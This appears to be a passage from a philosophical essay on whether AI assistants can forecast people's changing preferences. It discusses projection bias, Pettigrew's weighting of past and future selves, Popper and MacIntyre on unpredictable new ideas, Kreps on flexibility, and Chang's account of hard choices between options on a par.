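where *u* is her true enjoyment in each state. If α is 0, she predicts correctly, and if it is 1, she expects to feel exactly as she does now.

Part of their evidence is an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some workers chose when they were hungry and others when they were full. Some would receive the snack late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, and others just after lunch. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

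| | Will be hungry when it arrives | Will be full when it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The workers took their future hunger into account, since more of them chose an unhealthy snack for the late afternoon. But their hunger at the time of choosing also changed the share who chose one by 16 to 22 percentage points, although it would be irrelevant a week later. All of them had been hungry before, so inexperience can't explain this mistake.

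A forecaster that knew the size of the bias could correct for it. Suppose that α is 0.4 and that Ruth, while pregnant, rates the overnight flight at 8 out of 10. She predicts that after the birth she will rate it at 6. If her prediction is a blend of this kind, the true later rating is

(6 − 0.4 × 8) / 0.6 ≈ 4.7.

Her answer was wrong, but it still helped the assistant make a better forecast. Asking beforehand can be useful when a person has some idea of how she will change and her errors follow a pattern. Asking would not help if, as Paul thinks, she has no idea.

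*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) looked at changes over a much longer period. The researchers studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television show. Some participants reported how much their personality, values or preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared the predictions of people at each age with the memories of people ten years older, such as 18-year-olds with 28-year-olds (Live Science, *You May Not Recognize Yourself in 10 Years*). At every age, people remembered changing more than people ten years younger expected to change.

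The researchers also tested whether this could cost people money. Participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite musician perform in ten years. Others said they would pay an average of only $80 to see their favourite musician from ten years earlier perform now.

These results are weaker evidence than the snack experiment. Jarrett (2013) objected in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that they rely on people's memories of themselves, and that data on actual change would be more convincing. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, the younger participants' predictions may have been about right.

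Berreby also reports a different criticism from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose each of a person's favourite food, music, hobby, friend and holiday has a 30 percent chance of changing within ten years. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so she predicts no changes. On average, one and a half of the five will change, and there is an 83 percent chance that at least one will. She can know these odds and still give the same five answers. A gap between predictions and memories can therefore appear even when nobody is biased. In Ellenberg's view, only the study of personality compared like with like.

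An assistant that asks people about their future tastes could avoid this second problem by asking for probabilities. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she will stop liking a hotel is likely to answer yes when asked, "Will you still like this hotel in ten years?"

People who underestimate change make the same kind of mistake as many of the models tested so far, which tended to stick with old preferences or to predict too little movement in national opinion. Because these errors go in the same direction, averaging a person's forecast with a model's would not cancel them. Correcting each forecast with reports from people who have already changed would be better.

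### Whether the earlier or the later preferences should count

Even a perfect forecast of someone's future preferences leaves open whether she should acquire them. Paul imagines a woman who loves her life without children and has no wish to change it. All the evidence indicates that if she had a child, she would come to think parenthood far better than her current life. If she should do whatever will satisfy her most, it seems that she should have a child, and so replace the person she is with someone who wants something else. Her later satisfaction would be real, but it would come from fulfilling a preference that having the child had created. Paul points out that people also seem content after a frontal lobotomy, and nobody considers that a good reason to have one.

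Paul and Healy argue that an experiment may be unable to show whether an experience reveals what a person wanted all along or replaces it. They imagine psychologists who arrange for a vampire to bite a randomly chosen group of students. Few of the students want to be vampires beforehand, but afterwards all those who were bitten are delighted and none wants to go back. The students would give the same answers whether the bite had uncovered a hidden wish or created a new one. A drift model trained on these answers could correctly forecast every student's later preference without showing which had happened.

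The students' approval therefore doesn't settle whether somebody was right to have them bitten. Pettigrew discusses the same difficulty with policies that steer people towards a choice and count as legitimate if people approve of them afterwards. People may approve only because the policy changed their values. In a starker case from his book, Deborah has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish she had had a different one. She can predict that she will be glad she didn't wait, but that is a bad reason not to wait.

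Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. Each self assigns a utility to what happens, and the person should act on a weighted average:

*U* = α₁*U*₁ + α₂*U*₂ + … + α*ₙUₙ*,

where the weights add up to one. She uses only her present beliefs about what will happen, since good present beliefs already take account of everything she has learned.

His example is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a conservation officer and becoming a police officer. Conservation suits her values and would be worth 6 to her at every stage of her life. Police work is worth only 2 to her past and present selves, because it leaves little room for initiative, but it would teach her to value conformity and would then be worth 18. If *w* is the weight of her future self, police work scores

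2(1 − *w*) + 18*w* = 2 + 16*w*.

This is more than 6 if *w* is above 25 percent. A drift model can help with this calculation by estimating how likely her values are to change. If that chance were only 70 percent, and police work would otherwise still be worth 2, *w* would have to be above about 36 percent. But no forecast of her values determines what *w* should be.

The calculation also assumes that 18 for the later Aneri and 6 for the present one are on the same scale. Her choices at each time could show how she ranks the two jobs then, but not whether her later enthusiasm should count as 18 or as 9. If it counts as 9, the threshold would rise from 25 to 57 percent. Paul raises this problem of comparison and also objects that Pettigrew's method makes a person treat her future selves as if they were other people.

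Pettigrew thinks rationality puts few limits on the weights, though he offers considerations that may help in choosing them. A person might give more weight to selves who share her memories and values, or to past selves whose sacrifices have benefited her. For example, Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that by the time he retires he will want to keep the money. If he gives his retired self less weight because its values are so far from his own, he should make the commitment. Burri (2022), reviewing the book, reverses the example. Fernanda wants to spend the money on quirky portraits but will later want to give it to charity. The same reasoning favours the portraits, although her later values seem morally better. Burri concludes that Pettigrew's theory can accommodate almost any answer and so gives limited practical guidance.

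### Whether a model could forecast the weights

An AI might try to predict how much weight a person would give to her present and future selves. How Ruth has saved for retirement, for example, may show how much she gives up now for the sake of later. But these weights can change along with her other preferences. Suppose Aneri would now give her future self a weight of 20 percent, but as a police officer would think it should have been 60 percent. With the first weight, police work scores 5.2 and she should go into conservation. With the second, it scores 11.6 and she should join the police. Even if the model predicts both weights correctly, the present and later Aneri still disagree about which career she should choose.

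Averaging the two weights would require a further weight for each self's opinion about weights, which the selves could also dispute. They could settle this by each repeatedly replacing her opinion with an average of both, using her own current weights. After one round, the present Aneri would give her future self a weight of 28 percent, and the later Aneri would give that same self 44 percent. With more rounds, both figures would approach 33 percent. Police work would then score about 7.3, so she should join the police.

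A computer could carry out this procedure without asking Aneri anything. But she doesn't have to accept it, and she has a reason not to, since it leads to a job she wouldn't choose using her own weights. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew describes the present self as having the power to decide for all of a person's selves until the next one takes over. He thinks the present self owes the others some weight but has a lot of freedom in how much. If an AI picks a figure within that range, it takes over a decision that he leaves to her. A forecast of the figure she would pick is evidence of how she would use that power, if she would settle on one. Someone who has never thought about how much her future self should count may have no figure in mind until she has to choose.

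## Preferences that depend on ideas nobody has had yet

Many people today want to see the records that companies keep about them, correct the mistakes and delete the rest. This preference depends on an idea that nobody had in 1850. People asked then whether they wanted control over their personal data would not have understood the question. A forecaster who knew all about a person's tastes at the time, and how they would change with age, money and family, would not have found this preference among them. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre gave arguments which suggest that no forecaster could have predicted it.

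### Why new ideas are hard to predict

Popper was attacking *historicism*, by which he meant the belief that history develops according to laws, so that social scientists can foretell its course. A blog post by naimisha_forest, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out the argument as Popper gave it in the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*. The first three steps are:

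1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper found the second step convincing in itself. If knowledge grows, nobody can know today what people will first find out tomorrow. As naimisha_forest puts it, if someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

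Popper accepted that some prediction is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from prophecies ("Y will happen"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, so they know the conditions in advance as well as the laws. Human societies are neither isolated nor repetitive. A drift model's rule, *s*₂ = *f*(*s*₁, *c*), is a conditional prediction, so Popper's argument does not count against it. The difficulty arises when a forecaster must also supply the context *c* for a distant date, because *c* includes the ideas people will have come across by then.

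MacIntyre made a point related to Popper's in *After Virtue* (1981). As The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* summarises it, nobody could have predicted the invention of the wheel, because the prediction would have had to include the idea of a wheel, and anyone who had worked that out would already have invented it. MacIntyre lists three other sources of unpredictability: people cannot predict some of their own future actions, they respond to one another like players in a game, and trivial accidents can have large effects.

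MacIntyre argued in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that social scientists cannot give scientific explanations, because what they study is not predictable in the right way. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this and pointed out that it would make any social science impossible. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's argument but held that many events are unpredictable because the way people interpret themselves is part of what makes those events what they are. A woman in 1850 who hid her letters from her husband wanted something like control over her personal data, but she might have called it discretion. If Taylor is right, predicting the modern preference would have required predicting how people would describe themselves, as well as what machines they would build.

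### The argument applied to preferences

Popper's three steps carry over to preferences fairly directly:

1. What people will want depends partly on ideas they have yet to come across.
2. Nobody can predict those ideas.
3. So, to that extent, nobody can predict what people will want.

The first step is true, but many everyday preferences depend very little on new ideas. Ruth's choice of flight depends on money, sleep and her daughter's bath. Popper himself said he had ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani cites this limit in reply to readers of Popper who think all predictions about people are hopeless. He can predict, for instance, that his landlord will be upset if he stops paying rent. The argument therefore matters little for Ruth's next booking, but much more for an AI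 that manages somebody's affairs for decades.

The second step is a well-supported generalisation about new ideas, not a truth of logic. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper defines future knowledge as whatever people will know later and do not know now. It follows that nobody has any of it now, but not that there will be any. The article compares him to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true of any such question, but it doesn't show that the exam contains one. The article's author would still bet that discoveries nobody now expects will influence history, as they have in the past.

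The argument is strongest against the claim that an AI needs no further input of any kind. An AI that took in nothing after 1850 would still be serving the preferences of 1850, or its best guess at what had replaced them. Even if both steps hold, however, it does not follow that an AI should keep asking people what they want. Asking people in 1850 about personal data would have been useless, because they could not have said what they would want once they had the idea. Once the idea had spread, an AI could have read about it in the newspapers, added it to the context, and tried to forecast who would want what.

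### A predictor that has the idea first

Popper admitted that his short defence of the second step was not a proof. He said he had a proof elsewhere, which he published in 1982 in *The Open Universe*. The proof is meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) discuss three arguments for this kind of limit from Popper's 1950 paper. In two of them, Popper argues roughly that a physical predictor cannot fully describe its own act of describing or hold enough information about itself. The other relies on Kurt Gödel's work on mathematical questions that a formal system cannot settle. Popper suggested that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer such a question about the consistency of its own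 information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better computer could refuse to consider mathematical questions and print an error message, which would be easy to predict. They do not find the three arguments fully convincing and think that Popper may have agreed. In a more recent paper on free will, Takacs still defends the conclusion that even a fully deterministic agent cannot predict its own future states.

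Even if Popper's proof succeeds, it limits only what a predictor can know about itself. A father can predict that his six-year-old daughter will one day care about her pension, although she has no idea what a pension is. Sometimes people can also predict beliefs that depend on a discovery nobody has made yet. By September 1846, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams had independently calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the odd orbit of Uranus. Before Johann Galle found Neptune from Berlin that month, anyone with their figures could have made a good guess at what astronomers there would soon believe.

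MacIntyre's argument has the same gap. If predicting the wheel requires inventing it, nobody can correctly predict that the first wheel will appear next year. But to predict a preference, the forecaster only needs to have the idea before the people who will later hold the preference. An AI in 1850 that thought of large collections of records about private people, and saw what companies might do with them, could have predicted that people would want some control. It would have invented the idea itself, but it would still have been predicting other people's preferences.

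Having the idea would not have been enough, though, because most new ideas never lead to a widespread preference. If the AI had listed 200 things that people might come to want and exactly one caught on, it could have given each only a 0.5 percent chance without further evidence. It would also have needed to predict which inventions, accidents and scandals would make people care, and these are MacIntyre's other sources of unpredictability.

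Popper's proof becomes relevant again when an AI influences the people it is forecasting. Suppose an assistant answers questions for millions of people. They combine its ideas with their own and ask new questions, and its developers train its next version on these conversations. To predict what those people will want in 2036, the assistant would have to predict the ideas it will have given them by then. Those ideas are among its own future results, and they also depend on the new ideas its users will have.

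Rummens and Cuypers distinguish a predictor outside the system it studies from one embedded in it. A second AI that only watched the assistant and its users might in principle predict both. If its forecasts reached them, it would become embedded too, since people can change their behaviour in response to a forecast.

Despite these limits, an AI may still be able to make rough predictions about itself. A novelist may know that her next book will be about a murder before she knows who did it, and an AI may likewise foresee the subject of its later ideas. The limits also do not make it likely that people will keep ahead of the AI. But when nobody, including the AI, has had an idea yet, MacIntyre's argument applies to the AI as well as to people, and the AI cannot fully describe a preference that depends on that idea.

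### How much of a new preference a forecast has to contain

A forecaster may still know something about such a preference. Mises Wire mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build it. A forecaster can predict that a new preference will arise, what general kind it will be, or exactly what people will want. Imagine an AI that looks after a doctor's casebook in 1850.

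| What the forecast gets right | Example from 1850 | What the AI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That some new preference will arise | Patients will one day care about something in the casebook that nobody mentions now | Avoid steps that it cannot undo |
| The general kind | They will want more say over what strangers know about them | Rule out printing the casebook with their names |
| The content | They will want to see their entries, correct them and have them deleted on request | Set up a way for them to do this |

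Predicting that something new will arise takes no special insight. If people had acquired a preference that depended on a new idea in one year out of five, and the years were independent, the chance of at least one more in the next decade would be about 89 percent. Popper would call the past frequency a trend, not a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought trends could stop or reverse when the conditions behind them changed. Still, the forecast would give the AI a reason for caution, though the AI could not use it to decide whether to print the casebook or burn it.

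An AI in 1850 could also have guessed the general kind of preference, that people would object if new machines made their secrets easier to spread. People already sealed their letters, and doctors had sworn for centuries to keep their patients' secrets.

Whether the AI needs to know more depends on its options. If every plausible version of the preference counts against printing the casebook, the AI can leave it unprinted without knowing which version people will adopt. But a patient who wants more control may want her entries destroyed, or she may want a copy to take to another doctor. If the AI predicted only that she would want more control and burned the casebook, it might destroy entries she wanted to keep.

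To act without asking, an AI needs to predict a new preference only in enough detail to choose between its available actions. Predicting the general kind of preference may be enough for a coarse choice, but a finer one, such as whether to delete an entry or copy it, requires predicting the part of the preference's content that the choice depends on.

### Simulating the person who will have the idea

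A supporter of the counterargument could reply that the AI should simulate the people. If it could model Ruth, her family and her colleagues in enough detail, the simulated Ruth would eventually have the same new idea as the real one and form the same preference. The AI could simulate ten years in an afternoon and see the result. This is consistent with MacIntyre's point, because the idea would arise inside the computer before anybody outside had it, and the AI could then predict when Ruth would reach it.

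In practice, small errors might ruin the forecast. In *The Open Universe* (London Review of Books), the biologist John Maynard Smith describes how Popper used a result by the mathematician Jacques Hadamard to argue that tiny differences in starting conditions can lead to enormous differences later. If the mismatch between the simulation and Ruth's real life began at one part in a million and doubled every week, it would be as large as the life being simulated after about 20 weeks. Measuring her life a million times more accurately at the start would give the AI only about 20 more weeks.

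The AI could run the simulation many times with slightly different starting points. If Ruth hit on some idea in 900 runs out of 1,000, the exact starting point would hardly matter. Some ideas may be like this, as when Le Verrier and Adams independently predicted the position of Neptune. If she hit on it in only three runs, the AI would have little reason to act on it just because it was on the list. The runs might still produce the same general kind of preference, even if the specific version differed each time.

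A complete simulation would also have to contain the AI, because Ruth talks to it every day. That AI would be running a simulation too, with another copy of itself inside. Maynard Smith thinks that nothing smaller than the universe could hold the information needed to calculate the universe's future, and a computer has a similar problem containing a complete working model of itself. It could use a simpler model, but its predictions would be somewhat less accurate. Maynard Smith also endorses Popper's claim that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty", though an assistant doesn't need certainty to book flights.

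Suppose the simulation works anyway, and the AI asks the simulated Ruth what she wants. Whether this replaces human input depends on what she is. If she thinks, has ideas and forms preferences as a person does, then the AI is still relying on a person's input, but from the copy instead of the real Ruth. The copy may have interests of her own and may not want to spend a simulated decade answering the AI's questions.

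If the simulated Ruth is not a person, the AI has an excellent drift model with a conversational interface. As with any drift model, the AI would still need current information about the real Ruth, and would need to check the model's predictions against what she, or people like her, later came to want. It could work with less input from her, but it would still need some. Whether or not the simulated Ruth is a person, she cannot authorise a charge to the real Ruth's card.

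### Acting before the idea arrives

Decision theorists have studied what to do when a person cannot list everything that she may come to want. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps considers someone who first chooses a menu and only later chooses an option from it. If she does not know her future tastes, she may prefer a menu with two dishes to a menu with either dish alone. The value of a menu *M* is

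*V*(*M*) = Σ *p*(*t*) · max *u*(*z*, *t*),

where *t* is a possible future taste, *p*(*t*) is its probability, and the maximum is over the options *z* on the menu. In other words, she will pick whatever is best for her when the time comes.

Suppose Eliza, one of the doctor's patients in 1850, has to decide what happens to her entries in the casebook. The doctor can burn them, give them to her family, or let other doctors study them without her name. The value of each option to her, on an invented scale, depends on what she will care about later.

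| | If she cares most about secrecy | If she cares most about family illnesses | If she acquires a taste that she can't yet describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn them | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Give them to her family | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Let doctors study them unnamed | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Suppose first that she considers only secrecy and family illnesses, and thinks them equally likely. Burning the entries now is worth 5, and so is giving them to her family. If the doctor locks them in a drawer, she can choose later, which is worth (10 + 8)/2 = 9. She should be willing to give up to 4 units to keep both options open. Adding the third option would be worth nothing, since she would never choose it.

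Now suppose she sets aside a 10 percent chance for a taste she cannot describe, and divides the rest equally. The first two options together are worth 0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × 8 = 8.1, while all three are worth 9.1. She should give up as much as 1 unit to keep an option that looks pointless on every taste she can name. In *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (1992), Kreps suggests that people who want flexibility may be responding to possibilities they cannot describe.

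The numbers in the last column make the case look more definite than it is. Eliza cannot know which option will suit a taste she cannot describe. Kreps instead infers her possible future tastes from how she ranks menus. To learn how much Eliza values flexibility, an assistant therefore needs to see her choose between menus or rely on other people's choices. A menu also cannot include an option nobody has thought of, though keeping the entries will leave more of those options open than burning them would.

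An assistant that keeps Ruth's options open may never need to ask her what she wants. If it buys her a refundable ticket, it can wait until new ideas have arrived and then forecast again with better information. Popper gave similar advice on social policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he favoured pursuing one specific goal at a time, so that people can notice unwanted effects and correct them. An AI that followed this advice would try a change on a few of Ruth's bookings before applying it to all her travel, and would avoid plans that work only if nobody has a new idea.

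An assistant also needs a way to revise its beliefs when a new idea appears. Bayes' rule works only with possibilities the assistant has already listed. *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, proposes a rule for adding new ones. Each old possibility loses the same fraction of its probability to the new one, so the odds between the old possibilities stay the same.

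Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Ruth will want the morning flight, 30 percent for the overnight flight and 10 percent for an afternoon one. Then she mentions that she and the client could meet halfway, in Denver, which the assistant had never considered. If it gives Denver 20 percent, the others fall to 48, 24 and 8 percent, still in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1.

The rule provides no way to choose the 20 percent figure. The fixed ratio can also be wrong if the new idea is related to the old options. If Ruth likes Denver because she could be home the same night, it probably appeals most to people who would otherwise have wanted the morning flight. The assistant might then take all 20 points from the morning flight and leave the other two options unchanged.

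In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), Karni and Vierø model a person who assigns some probability to outcomes she cannot yet describe. An assistant could do this by adding "none of the above" to its list of what Ruth may want. If two of her last 40 answers to open questions were not on the list, 5 percent would be a reasonable starting probability for this entry. Without it, the value-of-information formula undervalues open questions, because it counts only answers the assistant can already list. "Morning or overnight?" would have seemed just as useful as "How would you like to do the March trip?", although only the second question invites Ruth to mention Denver.

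An assistant would not have found Ruth's idea in the newspapers or her past bookings. It might have found the idea in her messages, if she had written it down and let the assistant read them. Otherwise it would have had to ask her an open question or wait for her to mention it. Once she had mentioned it, the company behind the assistant could suggest a halfway meeting to other customers and use their reactions to forecast who else would want one. To keep finding such ideas, the company would need some customers to answer open questions, but not every customer before every trip.

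## Preferences made in the act of choosing

Someone who knows every relevant fact and idea may still have no preference between two careers. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks such a person can create a reason to choose one career by committing to it. If she is right, an AI cannot discover the person's preference beforehand, because it does not exist until the person commits.

### Options on a par

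Nadia has offers from a law firm and a philosophy department. The law job would give her financial security, and the philosophy job intellectual excitement. Unlike the expectant parent in Paul's argument, she has a good idea of what both lives would be like. After weeks of thought, she judges that neither job is better for her.

The jobs may then seem equally good. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) tests this by slightly improving one option. Suppose the law firm offers another $500 a year, the figure that *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) uses for a choice between accounting and music.

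1. Neither of the original jobs is better for Nadia than the other.
2. The law job with the raise is better than the law job without it.
3. The law job with the raise is still not better than the philosophy job.
4. If the original jobs were equally good, the raise would make the law job better than the philosophy job. It does not, so they are not equally good.

Some philosophers conclude that nobody can compare such jobs. Chang disagrees because people choose rationally between careers, which she thinks they couldn't do if the careers were incomparable. On her view, the jobs are *on a par*: similar in overall value but good in very different ways. She treats this as a fourth relation, alongside "better", "worse" and "equally good".

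| How the options compare | Do they differ in value? | Does the difference favour one? | Rational response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes | Choose it |
| Equally good | No | No | Pick either, for instance by tossing a coin |
| On a par | Yes | No | Commit to one, or drift into one |

Nadia commits by putting herself behind something that one job offers, such as the excitement of philosophy. Chang holds that this gives Nadia a new reason to take that job, which may then be the one she has most reason to take. Unlike a promise, a commitment doesn't need another person to accept it, and Nadia can withdraw it a moment later.

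She could also take the law job because it is safe or would please her parents, without standing behind either consideration. Chang calls this way of choosing "drifting", which is different from preference drift. Chang drifted into law herself. She says in *Making hard choices*, an interview New Philosopher put online in October 2026, that she chose law school as the safest option and committed to philosophy only later.

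Chang writes about reasons and values, which she distinguishes from preferences. But someone who commits to philosophy will normally come to prefer it, so her view matters for forecasting preferences. She tells New Philosopher that even an all-knowing god or AI would find a hard choice hard, because more information would not reveal a best option.

### Handing hard choices to people

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that machines that choose for people should recognise hard choices. She thinks a machine may toss a coin if it is merely uncertain which option is better. When options are on a par, how they compare never justifies a coin toss, and she thinks the machine should stop and wait for a person.

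*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which Chang and her colleagues are building simple versions of such systems. In recruitment, the system would flag a hard choice between candidates, and the hiring committee would decide which values mattered most. That decision would also affect how the system handled later candidates. The team is also developing an app that takes people through the values at stake in a personal decision and prompts them to say what they could commit to.

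In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer suggested that an AI that ignored parity would still do well in all the easy cases. Chang replied by comparing the AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of these choices has to be bad, but the child becomes the version of herself that her parents wanted.

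Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, explains why standard systems overlook parity. These systems learn by maximising an objective function, which gives each outcome a single number. No such function fits Nadia's judgements. If both jobs score 7, any raise puts the law job ahead. If they score differently, one already counts as better before the raise. The value-of-information formula has the same limitation, since it also gives every action a number.

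Goodman concludes that Russell's approach fails for hard choices, because a rational person's preferences may remain unsettled until she chooses. This mainly limits what a machine can learn before the choice. Once Nadia has committed to philosophy, she may turn down other law firms, and a machine can learn from that.

A machine could also recognise a hard choice by using several scoring functions with slightly different weights, as Kangyu Wang (2025) proposes in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. If the functions all favour the same option, the machine treats it as preferred, and if they disagree, it treats the choice as hard. Suppose the law job scores 9 for security and 4 for excitement, the philosophy job scores 4 and 9, and the raise lifts the law job's security to 9.5.

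| | Security has 40% of the weight | Security has 60% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Law job | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Law job with the raise | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Philosophy job | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Both functions score the law job higher with the raise, but only one scores it above the philosophy job, as Chang's test requires. Wang has not built such a system, and its designers would have to decide which weights are reasonable. A drift model could take the same form and forecast the range of rankings that Nadia would find acceptable next year.

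### Forecasting a commitment and making one

Nadia's sister may have watched her turn down safe options for twenty years and be sure that she will choose philosophy. Chang's view allows that the sister, or an AI, could be right. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* (Cheng, 2025) reports that Chang, in a talk in Oxford, accepted that machines can predict how people would commit. She added that human and machine values will still differ if the people do not actually commit.

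If Chang is right, an AI may be able to forecast which way Nadia will commit, but its forecast does not replace her commitment. A forecast that she will commit to philosophy does not give her the reason that committing would, just as a forecast of Ruth's approval does not authorise a charge to Ruth's card. Nadia's input here is an act as well as evidence, so this objection to line 1 of the argument for redundancy would apply even to a perfect drift model.

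A defender of the argument could reply that the AI should treat the commitment Nadia would make as though she had made it. But she might make different commitments in different circumstances. Perhaps she would commit to philosophy if she decided after dinner with her old tutor, and to law if she decided after a weekend with her father. The AI could know both of these things, and she would still not be committed to either. If it also predicted that the dinner would come first, it would know that she was going to choose philosophy, but she would not yet have committed to it.

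If the AI accepts the philosophy job for her, Nadia does not end up with a worse job, since neither job was worse than the other. She may also commit to it afterwards. But she loses the chance to make the choice herself, and how much that matters depends partly on how easily she can still change course. Kozlovski compares people facing hard choices to authors, who decide what kind of person the story is about, and thinks that handing these choices to an AI would give up that power, which is a serious worry when choosing a career but less so when choosing a hotel.

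Commitment also makes it harder to infer preferences from behaviour alone. Wang points out that someone who books a holiday in Lisbon rather than Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking it over. The booking is the same in each case. If Nadia drifted into law, an assistant that only observed her might conclude that she wanted a legal career and stop telling her about philosophy jobs. It could avoid this mistake by asking how she feels about her job in law.

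### Ignorance and vagueness

Nadia may have a preference she hasn't noticed. According to Wang, a minority of philosophers think that all hard choices are hard only because people lack knowledge. Chang answers with cases in which the chooser herself is the authority. Someone who has just tasted lemon sorbet and apple pie can judge that neither tastes better to her. She may then add whipped cream to the pie, find it improved, and still judge that neither dessert tastes better. Chang says the same about a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches.

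This answer is incomplete, because people can usually compare similar things more precisely than different ones. Suppose the philosophy job is worth as much to Nadia as the law job with another $3,000 a year, but she cannot detect differences of less than $10,000 between such unlike jobs. She can still easily tell that the $500 raise improves the law job. She will then make every judgement in Chang's test even though she slightly prefers philosophy, a preference that an AI with enough data might find. Chang recommends making the improvement large enough to be unmistakable, but that only ensures Nadia can tell the two law jobs apart.

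Another possibility is that "a better career for Nadia" is vague, as "tall" is, so there may be no fact about which job is better. Chang objects that it would then be fine to make the phrase precise in any way one liked, or to toss a coin, and that people should not treat a hard choice this way. Wang agrees about grave decisions, such as that of Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. But he thinks tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona is entirely appropriate.

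These explanations have different consequences for an AI.

| Why the choice is hard | Is there a preference to find before she chooses? | What an AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| She does not know which job she prefers | Yes | Find the preference and act on it |
| "Better" is vague | No definite one | Settle the matter arbitrarily |
| The jobs are on a par | No | Leave her to commit or drift |

Nadia's lack of a preference therefore does not by itself show that the AI should ask her. It also has to matter that she is the one who settles the question. People who reject parity may still think this matters, for instance because it is her life, but they need a separate argument.

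### Too many hard choices

Chang thinks hard choices are common and can include choices between hairstyles or toasters. An assistant that stopped to ask the user about each one would be exhausting. Wang argues that handing hard choices back to people can also be dangerous. A self-driving car might face many on one journey, and returning control to the driver each time would defeat the car's purpose and create hazards. He expects similar problems in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military systems. *The Specification Trap* (2025) likewise says that deferring to human judgement on each decision does not scale.

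Wang also asks why AI systems should have to recognise hard choices, since people have long let ordinary software choose for them without requiring this of it. He grants that the question becomes more pressing as AI systems take on more general tasks with less supervision.

Chang's view allows more delegation than her proposal suggests. She considers drifting a rational response, though she tells Cherwell that it would be a shame. Her objection to tossing a coin also concerns only how the options compare, which she distinguishes from outside considerations such as saving time. Ruth, the frequent traveller, could therefore let her assistant pick between hotels that are on a par and decide for herself whether to move to Seattle.

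People can also settle a hard choice once by adopting a rule. Wang describes how researchers simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. Sharing livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients fairer access, but it increases transport time and cost. The researchers identified the policies that no other policy beat on every measure, and left policymakers to choose among them. Once the policymakers have chosen, an algorithm can rank patients for each liver without further human input.

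Goodman gives a similar example from the design of AI systems. A program that recommends job candidates needs a mathematical definition of fairness, and researchers have shown that several plausible conditions for fairness cannot, in general, all be met at once. Goodman regards the choice between definitions as a hard choice that only people can settle, by committing to one. The mathematical result shows that there is a trade-off, but it doesn't show that the definitions are on a par, because one may still be better than the others.

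With a rule like this, an AI asks fewer questions, but it still needs human input. If people can withdraw their commitments at any time, as Chang thinks, an AI that follows an old commitment needs some way to learn that the person has withdrawn it.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Psychologists have a different reason to doubt that preferences exist before anyone asks about them. Goodman quotes Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who wrote that "people's preferences are often constructed in the process of elicitation". Their evidence includes *preference reversals*, in which people rank the same two options differently depending on how they are asked.

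In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic gave 173 students six pairs of bets. One pair was:

- a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
- a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose a bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the students, 127 (73 percent) asked a higher price for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. If they had only been careless, they should have made the opposite reversal about as often, but most never did.

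The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws more attention to the chance of winning. Neither answer simply reports a ranking the student already had. The students also did not commit to anything in Chang's sense, and many may not have noticed that they had reversed themselves. The experiment is evidence that questions can shape preferences, but not that people create reasons by choosing.

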